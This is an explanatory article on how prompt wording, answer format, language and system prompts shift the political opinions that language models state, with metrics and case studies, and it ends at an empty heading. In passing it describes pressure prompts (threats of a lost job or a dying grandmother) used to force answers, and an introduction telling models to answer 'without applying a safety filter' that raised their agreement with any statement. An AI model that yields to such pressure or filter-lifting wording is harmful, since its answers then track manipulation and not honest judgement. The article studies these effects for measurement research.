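# How question wording changes the opinions and values that language models state

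## What are wording effects, and why do they matter for claims about a model's opinions?

A wording effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is phrased rather than what it asks about. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show such effects when asked about politics or morals. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the statement that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". GPT-3.5 agreed when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" on the statement but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view".

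Either answer on its own would support a confident claim about what GPT-3.5 thinks of sex outside marriage, but the two claims would contradict each other. This is a problem for anyone who wants to describe a model's politics by asking it questions, including researchers, companies that sell models and governments that buy them. Such questions directly reveal a stated opinion, which is the position a model expresses when asked. The term doesn't assume that the model believes anything.

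### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Usually the pick is a random draw from the probabilities, known as sampling. A setting called temperature governs how much chance enters. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

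$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a model can answer only "agree" or "disagree", with scores of 2.0 and 1.6. At temperature 1 it answers "agree" about 60% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 about 69%. At temperature zero the program takes the most likely token, so the answer is always "agree". If a new phrasing raises the score of "disagree" to 2.1, the share of "agree" at temperature 1 falls from 60% to about 48%, but at temperature zero the answer switches from always "agree" to always "disagree". Röttger and colleagues worked at temperature zero, so the reversal on sex outside marriage could reflect a large change in the underlying probabilities or a very small one.

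A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a political statement, it may continue with a rebuttal, as in an online argument, or with the next item of a questionnaire. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies (instruction tuning) and on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The assistant then replies in the first person and in a fairly even voice, which makes it natural to talk about its opinions. But it still computes probabilities for the next token, and those depend on every word of the prompt. Many recent assistants write out some reasoning before they answer, and the answer then depends on that reasoning too.

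### Questionnaires made for people

Most studies of models' stated opinions take their questions from surveys designed for people. A popular one is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements about the economy, the respondent's country, personal and social values, religion and sex. Respondents rate each statement, such as "All authority should be questioned", on a four-point Likert scale, an ordered set of options that here runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no neutral point. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

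Researchers also take questions from opinion polls. Durmus and colleagues (2023) used questions from the Global Attitudes surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Other questions come from voting advice applications, which compare a voter's answers on policy statements with parties' positions. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) drew their baseline questions from the national election studies of the United States, Britain and Australia. Some researchers have models vote for or against parliamentary motions instead of answering questionnaires, as described in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026).

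Researchers can use the same questionnaire but ask the model to answer in different ways. A forced-choice prompt requires the model to pick one of the listed options. An open-ended prompt lets it answer in free text, and a person or another model must then classify the position in that text. Of the twelve early studies using the Political Compass Test that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, ten forced a choice. When Röttger and colleagues tested models without forcing a choice, the models often took no side.

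Researchers began testing ChatGPT's politics within weeks of its release in November 2022. David Rozado published results on his blog that December. Hartmann and colleagues followed in January 2023 with a study that relied mainly on Dutch and German voting advice applications but also used the Political Compass test. Motoki and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same test and also had it answer while impersonating Brazilian and British voters. These studies gave ChatGPT its reputation as left-wing on economics and libertarian on social questions.

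There were signs in the same early work that the placement depended on the test. Hartmann's group tried five variants of the compass, and GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant each time, but it looked much more centrist when the researchers negated the statements. Motoki's group shuffled the order of the statements 100 times and found substantial variation between runs. The results therefore supported the quadrant better than the exact point on the map, although people tended to compare the points.

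The compass is still in use. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave it to five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French. Maxim Lott runs a public website, TrackingAI, that quizzes chatbots with it every day. His prompt limits the chatbot to the four answer choices and encourages two to five sentences of justification. He chose it after long testing to find a neutral prompt that every chatbot would answer. If a chatbot refuses, the site asks ten times, and if it keeps refusing, the site scores it on the most recent answer it gave. Keeping the prompt constant is a reasonable way to track change over time, but it cannot show whether another equally neutral prompt would place the same chatbots elsewhere on the compass.

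### What survey research had already found in people

Pollsters had met this problem by 1941, when Donald Rugg published a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample hear different versions of a question. One half heard "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% of the first half would not allow such speeches, but only 54% of the second half would forbid them.

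The effect has held up well, though not for every subject. *Lack of Replication or Generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) mentions 36 replications of Rugg's experiment in ten countries and seven languages. Frankovic adds two results from the 1989 General Social Survey, a recurring survey of Americans. In that survey, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, and 32% said it should not allow them. For a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were nearly equal, at 34% and 35%. The common explanation, according to *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), is that the verbs carry extreme connotations, so a person with a mild objection may say "no" both to allowing something and to forbidding it.

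Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied wording effects systematically. In *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (1977), they varied choices that every survey designer must make: whether to use agree/disagree statements or a choice between alternatives, whether to use open or closed answers, whether to include a middle option, and whether to offer an explicit way to give no opinion. Some of these choices changed the apparent link between people's answers and their education, and so would change a researcher's conclusions about who holds which opinions.

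One of their experiments is directly relevant to the compass, which consists entirely of agree/disagree items. In 1974, 47% of Americans agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. When the question instead listed the alternatives, including that men and women are equally suited, 33% said men were better suited. Researchers usually suspect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) reports that agree/disagree answers are also less reliable than answers to comparable questions whose options name what is being measured.

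Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, found that by 1982 the two figures had dropped to 38% and 24%. Either form of the question, used consistently, would have shown the same decline, even though the two forms gave different levels. Levy Yeyati and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a fixed questionnaire would similarly rank models correctly while mismeasuring each one's position. They compared five models, which makes ten pairs, and the order reversed in four or five of those pairs when the questionnaire changed from English to Spanish or French, though some of the pairs had nearly equal scores to begin with.

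Researchers disagree about why people behave this way. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that large parts of the public have no meaningful attitude on many issues and, out of politeness, pick an option almost at random. His critics replied that people do have stable attitudes, but surveys measure them with a lot of error. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), Zaller and Feldman rejected both accounts. They start from the fact that people's answers are unstable. In interviews six months apart, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer to the same question, when chance alone would produce about 30%.

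Zaller and Feldman's theory has three axioms. The first is that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, where a consideration is any reason to favour one side. The second is that people answer a question by averaging over the considerations that are salient at that moment. The third is that salience depends partly on chance, but favours whatever the person has thought about recently. Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education, and a month later wanted cuts because government was too big. The teacher need not have changed their mind or answered at random, because the question had brought different considerations to mind each time. When interviewers asked people to say what came to mind before they answered, roughly three quarters showed some sign of conflict.

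This account is closer to what language models do than Converse's is. A model's training text contains arguments on both sides of most public questions, and the words of a prompt make some continuations more likely than others. Random answering also explains the opening case poorly, because changing "thoughts" to "view" reversed the answer even at temperature zero, where there is no random sampling. However, the resemblance is in the pattern of answers and is not evidence that a model weighs reasons as a person does.

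Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can give a model both versions of a question in separate conversations, with nothing carried over, and compare the answers item by item. Levy Yeyati and colleagues send every compass statement in its own call, so that no earlier answer can influence a later one. With people, Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, prefers to give each person only one version, because people remember their earlier answer and try to stay consistent with it, and they may look for a difference in meaning when an interviewer seems to repeat a question. But this design can't show which individuals would have changed their answer, and changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

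### Five kinds of change

A changed answer is evidence against a claim about a model's opinion only if the answer should have stayed the same. Whether it should have depends on what the researcher changed, so it helps to distinguish five kinds of change: paraphrase, polarity, answer format, loaded wording and surrounding instructions.

A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep a question's meaning, such as replacing "opinion" with "view", so the answer should stay the same. Whether it does depends on the model. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), rewording the question had no effect on GPT-4o but was the most effective way of changing the answers of Grok-3-mini, a small model from Elon Musk's xAI. People can disagree about what counts as the same meaning. The study of parliamentary motions treats more and less assertive phrasings as equivalent,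 but a cautious respondent might reasonably agree with only the milder one.

Polarity is the difference between an affirmative question and its negation. A respondent with a consistent position who agrees with "they should" ought to disagree with "they should not". Agreement with both suggests acquiescence. This test works only if the two statements are true negations of each other. Someone who thinks the rich are taxed the right amount can consistently reject both "the rich are too highly taxed" and "the rich are not taxed enough". "Forbid" and "not allow" are closer to equivalent, but Rugg's respondents evidently perceived a difference, and a model that has learned from human text may reproduce it.

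Whether a change in answer format should affect the answer depends on what is changed. The order of the options and the letters or numbers that label them carry no information about the issue. Krosnick's standard for people, that an accurate answer should be the same whatever the order of the choices, applies equally to models. Removing a neutral option can reasonably change the answer, because a respondent with no preference must then report one. Adding a "don't know" option can matter just as much. In 1974 Schuman and Presser offered Americans the option of saying that they did not know enough to judge whether the courts were too harsh on criminals. "Don't know" answers rose from 7% to 29%, while the balance among those who took a side barely moved.

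Loaded wording uses terms or assumptions associated with one political side. The mildest form is a contested term. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ask the same policy question about "undocumented migrants" and about "illegal immigrants". They acknowledge that such terms are not strictly synonymous, since a label can also characterise the people it names. Still, the policy is the same under either name, and a model that supports it under one and opposes it under the other has no clear position on it. Silber and colleagues show that such effects in people can vary by country. In a 1974 American experiment, 65.8% would have let an opponent of religion speak in public, and 71.7% would have allowed him "the freedom to speak". When Silber's group repeated this in eleven countries, the word "freedom" made a difference in the five where freedom is an especially prominent value. A loaded premise goes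 further than a loaded term. A question that opens by mentioning the strain of immigration on public services gives the model a reason to favour one answer, and the model may legitimately change its answer in response.

Surrounding instructions are everything in the prompt apart from the question and its options, including the role the model should play, facts about the user, earlier turns of the conversation, and a demand for a one-word reply. The nearest equivalent in surveys of people is the preceding question. Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans said they would admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% said so if the interviewer had first asked about American reporters in Russia. The earlier question brought up fairness, which is relevant, so the answers that followed it are no less reasonable. It is also not a fault if ChatGPT answers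 differently when a researcher tells it to impersonate a Brazilian voter, because it is following the instruction. Facts about the user are harder to judge. If the user is a conservative, the model may have good reason to choose other examples or explain other terms, but the user's politics have no bearing on whether the rich pay too much tax.

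## How is a wording effect measured and told apart from chance?

A model that samples its answers can give different answers to identically worded questions. Before attributing a changed answer to new wording, a researcher needs to repeat the original prompt and see how often the answer changes anyway.

Some models change their answers more often than others when the same prompt is repeated. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played survey respondents. Each model received the same prompt, with the same respondent's profile, ten times at a low temperature of 0.2. The experiment measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On one survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 0.97, but GPT-5.4-mini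 scored only 0.60. A single changed answer from GPT-5.4-mini is therefore much weaker evidence of a wording effect than one from either of the other two models.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always make a model give the same output to identical requests. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which outputs still varied.

### Flip rate, entropy and divergence

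The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes. If $a_i$ is the answer to question $i$ in the original wording and $a_i'$ the answer in the new wording, then over $N$ questions

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq a_i'],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a change and 0 otherwise. A flip rate of 0.2 means that one answer in five changed.

The measured effect of wording depends on how the researcher obtains each answer. Some researchers use the model's likeliest answer, or its most common answer over several runs. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) instead pairs individual runs of the two prompts and calculates the share of pairs whose answers differ. The model from the previous section agrees 60% of the time under one phrasing and 48% under another, so its likeliest answer changes from agree to disagree. When runs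 are paired across the two phrasings, the answers differ 50.4% of the time. But two runs of the first phrasing already differ 48% of the time, so almost all of the apparent instability is variation between runs of the same prompt.

When a question is asked in more than two wordings, researchers can report the share of wordings that produce the most common answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*. A model that gives the same answer under seven of ten wordings scores 0.7.

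Normalised entropy measures how widely the answers spread when the prompt stays the same. For $K$ options with probabilities $p_k$, it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

The normalized entropy of a model's answers is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if all options are equally likely. With two options, an 80/20 split gives 0.72. Entropy alone cannot show a wording effect, because a model that agrees 80% of the time under one wording and disagrees 80% of the time under another has the same entropy under both.

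Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two sets of probabilities directly. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities under the two wordings and $M$ is their average,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac12 \sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the answer probabilities under two wordings is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the wordings never produce the same answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The divergence is about 0.02, but the flip rate does not change because "yes" is still the most likely answer. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 gives a divergence of about 0.12.

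The divergence doesn't show which way the answer moved. To find the direction, a researcher has to keep the sign of the change in probability. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, so the effect looked negligible by that measure. But changing a man to a woman consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, a small bias with a clear direction.

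These finer measures need the model's token probabilities, which are not available for closed models such as Claude. Researchers can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but the number of repeats then matters even more.

### What a paraphrase can and cannot control for

Repeating a prompt measures how much a model's answers vary by chance. To tell whether the model is sensitive to a particular word or to any edit, researchers also need to test other edits. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%. From the first figure alone, readers would have suspected gender bias. A political test that replaces "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" needs the same comparison.

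In another of their experiments, on medical triage, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than repeated runs would produce. Only two of those 14 also showed more change than a paraphrase produced. For this comparison to be fair, the paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the wording change being tested. On one triage question, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%.

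These measurements assume that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, but the paraphrase is usually written by another language model. Researchers commonly check this by having people read the paraphrases. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) read 657 paraphrases of controversial questions and removed three. They also asked 546 annotators whether sets of paraphrases asked the same thing. One rejected paraphrase asked whether the government had a responsibility to offer undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship, while the original asked whether it should offer one. A person could easily answer yes to one and no to the other. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had two reviewers audit 100 rewritten dilemmas. The models in that study gave inconsistent answers to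 4% to 13% of dilemmas even when the wording was unchanged.

Reading the paraphrases catches obvious changes in meaning, but no procedure can guarantee that they are equivalent to the original. Yang and colleagues point out that when a paraphrase shifts the meaning, the baseline becomes too large and a real effect is less likely to exceed it. A targeted change may therefore have an effect of its own even if it changes the answers no more than a paraphrase does.

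The number of paraphrases matters too. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had models play shoppers and asked whether they would buy sneakers. They split 50 paraphrases of the same message into two halves and compared the halves with standard statistical tests. The tests should have reported a difference about 5% of the time, but in some set-ups they did so more than 80% of the time. This happened because a given wording tends to shift all the simulated shoppers' answers in the same direction, so answers from shoppers who read the same few wordings are not independent. With the same total number of runs, Helm and Priebe got more statistical power from 20 wordings run five times each than from five wordings run 20 times each, for nearly every model.

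### Variation within a prompt and between prompts

The law of total variance puts the two sources of variation into one equation. Let $Y$ be the answer, with 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree", and let $s$ be the wording. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid s)] + \mathrm{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s]).$$

The first term is the average variance within a prompt, or how much the answer varies when the same wording is repeated. The second, called prompt sensitivity, is the variance of the expected answer between prompts.

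Suppose a model agrees with probability 0.8 under five wordings and 0.4 under five others, so that it agrees 60% of the time overall. A yes/no answer with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the total variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The variance is 0.16 under each of the first five wordings and 0.24 under each of the others, which averages to 0.20. Each wording's agreement rate differs from the overall rate by 0.2, so the variance between wordings is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Wording therefore accounts for a sixth of the variance in this model's answers, and chance accounts for the other five sixths.

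If the same model always gives its most likely answer, it agrees every time under the first five wordings and disagrees every time under the others. The variance within prompts falls to 0, and the variance between them rises to 0.25. The model's answers are now perfectly consistent when one wording is repeated, but depend entirely on which wording is used. Its overall rate of agreement also falls from 60% to 50%, even though its underlying probabilities haven't changed.

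Deterministic decoding can also conceal a wording effect. If the probabilities of "agree" were 0.8 and 0.6, the most likely answer would be "agree" under all ten wordings, and both parts of the variance would be zero. Deterministic decoding exaggerates the effect when the probabilities fall on opposite sides of one half, and conceals it when they fall on the same side. Kamal and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero so that any change would come from the prompt. This is a sound way to test whether the most likely answer changes, but, as with GPT-3.5's reversal on sex outside marriage, it doesn't show how far the probabilities moved.

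A few runs per wording give only a rough estimate of each probability. In the first example, five runs per wording would add about $0.20/5 = 0.04$ to the apparent variance between wordings, as much as the real effect.

### The compass under 300 configurations

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, applied this decomposition to the Political Compass Test. The test's scoring formula is proprietary, so they first estimated it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the coordinates it returned. On 50 sets kept aside for checking, the model's typical error was about 0.003 points on a scale from −10 to +10.

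The reconstruction showed that only 18 of the 62 statements affect the economic axis, while 43 affect the social axis. One statement, about restricting multinationals' ability to create monopolies, affects neither. To compensate, the test gives the economic statements more weight. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the score by 1.11 points on average for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. This makes the economic score noisier. If a model answered at random, its economic score would have a standard deviation of about 2 points and its social score about 1.2, so a single random run could easily be mistaken for a mild ideology.

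According to Debevc and colleagues, a model that always picked the first option would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half. Agreement counts in one direction on nine economic statements and in the other direction on the remaining nine, so identical answers cancel out. The social statements split 12 to 31, so identical answers push the score to one side.

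The group tested eight open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They varied the language (14 in all), the introduction, the phrasing of the instruction, the symbols for the options, the order of the options and several other features. There were too many combinations to test them all, so they drew 300 configurations for each condition, chosen to cover every setting about evenly. They calculated the expected score from the model's probabilities for the four options instead of sampling answers. They averaged over four arrangements of the options to cancel out any bias toward a position or symbol.

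Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move it about as much as French or German, so the amount of training text in a language does not fully explain the effect. Instruction phrasing and answer format also had effects clearly larger than chance for most models, although placing the options before the question had less effect than language. With so many configurations, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant, so the effect sizes are more informative than the significance tests. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without role-play instructions, and with them its score ranged from −7.42 to +6.94. A shift of 0.8 points from −2.73 would leave the model on the left, but could easily change its rank among similar models.

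One introduction, which told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a much larger effect. When the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this introduction moved the social score in the authoritarian direction in all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. It also raised agreement with the compass's statement on astrology by more than one step on the four-point scale. The shift therefore looks more like a greater willingness to agree with any statement than a political change.

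Writing an answer before choosing an option seemed to matter even without that introduction. Debevc and colleagues had the models answer in free text, in English, and then choose the matching option. Compared with choosing directly, ordinary chat moved the average score 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, though the uncertainty intervals across models included zero. Chat with Qwen's reasoning mode on moved it by 1.91 and 1.54 points. These comparisons rest on only 12 matched prompts per model. The comparison between Qwen with and without reasoning has many more. In that comparison, reasoning moved the economic score 0.33 points to the left and roughly halved the spread of social scores between prompts. The two modes used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The steadier score also differed from the original, so it was not simply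 a more precise measurement of the same thing.

The study also supports the warning about deterministic decoding. Debevc and colleagues recalculated the results for the four largest models at temperatures from 0 to 2, and the total variation stayed roughly the same. Lowering the temperature reduced variation within prompts and increased it between them, especially for Qwen. Similarly, Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, found that deterministic decoding did not reduce their Negation Sensitivity Index, the largest gap in a model's endorsement rate between framings of one proposal.

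### Why a score near the centre may not mean moderation

After averaging, the larger models still fell in the left-libertarian quadrant, as ChatGPT did in early studies, while the smallest models stayed near the centre. This difference does not by itself show that small models are moderate or that models become more political as they grow.

The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored in the centre because its strong answers in opposite directions cancelled out, not because its answers were moderate. It chose a "strongly" option on almost 80% of the statements, whereas a moderate respondent would mostly choose "agree" or "disagree". Its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction exactly half the time, as random answers would, compared with about 70% of the time for Gemma 3 27B. When told to be a centrist, Gemma 3 27B cut its use of the "strongly" options from about 60% to under 30%, while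 the direction of its answers changed little. So at least some of the apparent leftward movement with size occurs because larger models are better able to respond to what the statements say.

Averaging over option orders makes it more important to check the individual answers. It removes the false +4.36 of a model that always picks the first option, but moves that model to the centre, where it looks like a moderate. Averaging also cannot remove acquiescence, because a model that agrees with every statement does so wherever "agree" appears in the list. Even a real central position has no fixed political meaning, because the test dates from 2001 and there is no reason to think that its zero point matches the average opinion of any present-day public.

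The same problem can arise with any questionnaire. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large official survey of US households, to 43 models. After averaging over the order of the options, they found that the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options (normalised entropy close to 1) on every question, even those that nearly all Americans answer the same way. Earlier researchers had compared models' answers with those of demographic groups to see whose opinions the models represented. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared closest to whichever group's answers were most evenly spread, which is a simpler explanation for such matches.

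## What happens when a model is not forced to pick an option?

Researchers can score a model on a questionnaire only if it picks an option for every item, and many models don't do this unless the prompt tells them to. Most early studies therefore added an instruction to choose. Röttger and colleagues, whose work influenced much of the later debate, studied how that instruction affects the answers. They tested ten models, since replaced by newer ones: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two versions of a small model from the French company Mistral, and Zephyr, a variant of the Mistral model.

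### The compass with and without force

Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve early studies that used the Political Compass Test. Some of the researchers described forcing a choice as a way to uncover the model's true politics, and one group wrote that forcing a choice gave the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". All twelve studies tested a version of GPT-3.5, but only three tested any openly available model, and only three checked whether answers were robust to anything beyond repeating the same prompt. Early claims about the politics of language models therefore relied heavily on one family of models, answering under an instruction that ordinary users seldom give.

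In the first experiment, the prompt listed the four options but did not tell the model to pick one. An answer counted as valid if it chose exactly one option. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth GPT model gave one. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements. The two Mistral models had the highest rates, at 75.8% and 71.0%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, had already found similar results when they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand.

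The invalid answers were rarely refusals. The researchers sampled 100 of them and found that 95 included a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion. But 63 went on to argue for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only six were refusals. An answer that disclaims any opinion and then argues for one side could still influence a reader, yet it has to count as missing on the compass.

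The second experiment added four instructions of increasing force. The first asked only for the option's label. The second told the model that it had to pick an option, the third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would die. One Mistral model gave a valid answer every time under all four. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the statements, while GPT-4 gave almost none under any of the instructions. The Llama 2 models followed the first two instructions but stopped answering under the last two. So the choice of instruction partly determined which models a researcher could place on the compass.

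In the third experiment, Röttger and colleagues kept the threat of a lost job and reworded only the opening question in ten ways. They used the two models that answered most reliably under that threat, one version of Mistral and one of GPT-3.5. Mistral agreed with 14 of the 62 statements under some wordings and disagreed with them under others, and GPT-3.5 did the same with 23. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" the statements instead of for its "perspective" moved it from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic axis and from −5.2 to −3.5 on the social one. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, but each moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the compass's 2020 chart.

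In the last experiment, Mistral and GPT-3.5 wrote about each statement instead of choosing an option. The ten prompt templates were for texts such as a blog post or an opinion piece, and GPT-4 classified the position in each text. Its classifications matched human labels in 99% of cases for Mistral and 100% for GPT-3.5. The majority answer changed on 23 statements for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5, always from agreement to disagreement.

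Röttger and colleagues describe the result as a shift towards right-leaning libertarian answers. On the social axis, their percentages correspond to libertarian shifts on 9 of 13 changed statements for Mistral and 11 of 13 for GPT-3.5. But agreement counts as authoritarian on 31 of the 43 social statements, so a model that became readier to disagree with everything would shift in the libertarian direction on about nine statements in 13. On the economic axis, 7 of 10 changes for Mistral and 4 of 6 for GPT-3.5 went to the right, but these are too few to establish much. Acquiescence is a simpler explanation, as the two models may have agreed more readily with a statement when they only had to choose a label than when they had to write a text defending it.

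The models were still sensitive to wording when they wrote their own answers instead of choosing an option. Mistral contradicted itself between prompt templates on 10 statements and GPT-3.5 on 13. These numbers are lower than in the multiple-choice experiment, but Röttger and colleagues warn that a general tendency to disagree could explain the difference. The writing prompts also still told the models to take a clear stance, so the experiment does not show what they would have written if they had been free to take no side.

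Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in ways that match how people are likely to use them in a particular application, and reporting extensive robustness tests with any result. They also recommend that researchers limit their claims to the setting they tested instead of making global claims about a model's values.

In a much larger study, *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) gave six models the 62 compass statements in 420 prompt variations and collected about 156,000 responses. They too found that closed and open answers led to different compass results. They then searched the models' written justifications for tropes, meaning phrases with similar content that recur across prompts. Similar justifications recurred across models and prompts, even where the stances differed.

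This makes a flip harder to interpret. Two answers on opposite sides count as a complete reversal, even though they may share many of the same arguments. Zaller and Feldman's respondents also drew on a fairly stable set of considerations while their answers changed. A classifier that records only "agree" or "disagree" would miss what the answers have in common. But if the same argument can accompany opposite stances, a model's repeated use of it is weak evidence about which side the model will take next time.

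### The Washington Post test of 2026

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published by The Washington Post in June, tested six models without giving them options or telling them to take a side. It put 30 political questions to each model and recorded whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. A system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, limited answers to 30 words, required ninth-grade English, and told the models not to write in the first person, mention the prompt or "give the essay a title". The researchers had used the same instructions but allowed longer answers.

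GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because Schaul also asked every question five times and the shares stayed fairly stable. OpenAI could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products.

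A critic of the test then repeated it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and removed its constraints in stages. With the Post's prompt, the results were similar to the originals. The left-only shares then fell at every stage:

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Replication with the Post's prompt | similar to the Post's | 38.0% |
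| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without the system prompt or the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The table combines two kinds of change. In the first four rows, only the format changes, so the fall from 80% to 34.0% for GPT-5.5 is a format effect. The last row keeps the same format but changes the questions. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed, for example, a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans would presumably oppose that too, so answering "no" is weak evidence that a model leans left.

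The answers in the last row are a subset of those in the row above, so GPT-5.5 did not behave differently there. The percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model before the cut (30 questions, asked five times each) and 95 after it. On that count, 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers were to the 11 questions that the critic dropped. Its left-only share was about 65% on those questions and 15.8% on the rest. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were also to dropped questions. The cut is reasonable if the aim is to measure balance on disputes that divide the parties, but it should not count as evidence that the Post's format distorted the answers. Comparing answers to the remaining 19 questions with and without the Post's prompt would measure the distortion on mainstream disputes alone.

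The word limit leaves less room for a second side, but it is less clear why the rest of the prompt mattered so much. When the critic tested its sentences separately, the ban on giving "the essay" a title seemed to have more influence than the demand for simple English. Perhaps the word "essay" made the answers less politically balanced by leading the models to argue for one position, as essays often do. Results from rewordings without that word were consistent with this explanation, but the differences were within the margin of error.

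However, the Post's prompt still allowed two-sided answers. Gemini usually fitted both sides into 30 words, so its gap from GPT-5.5 reflects a real difference in how the two models answer when space is short. GPT-5.5 also gave more left-only answers than Claude at every stage of the replication, so the change of format affected the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Claude much less than it affected the headline figure of 80%.

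### The lean that remained

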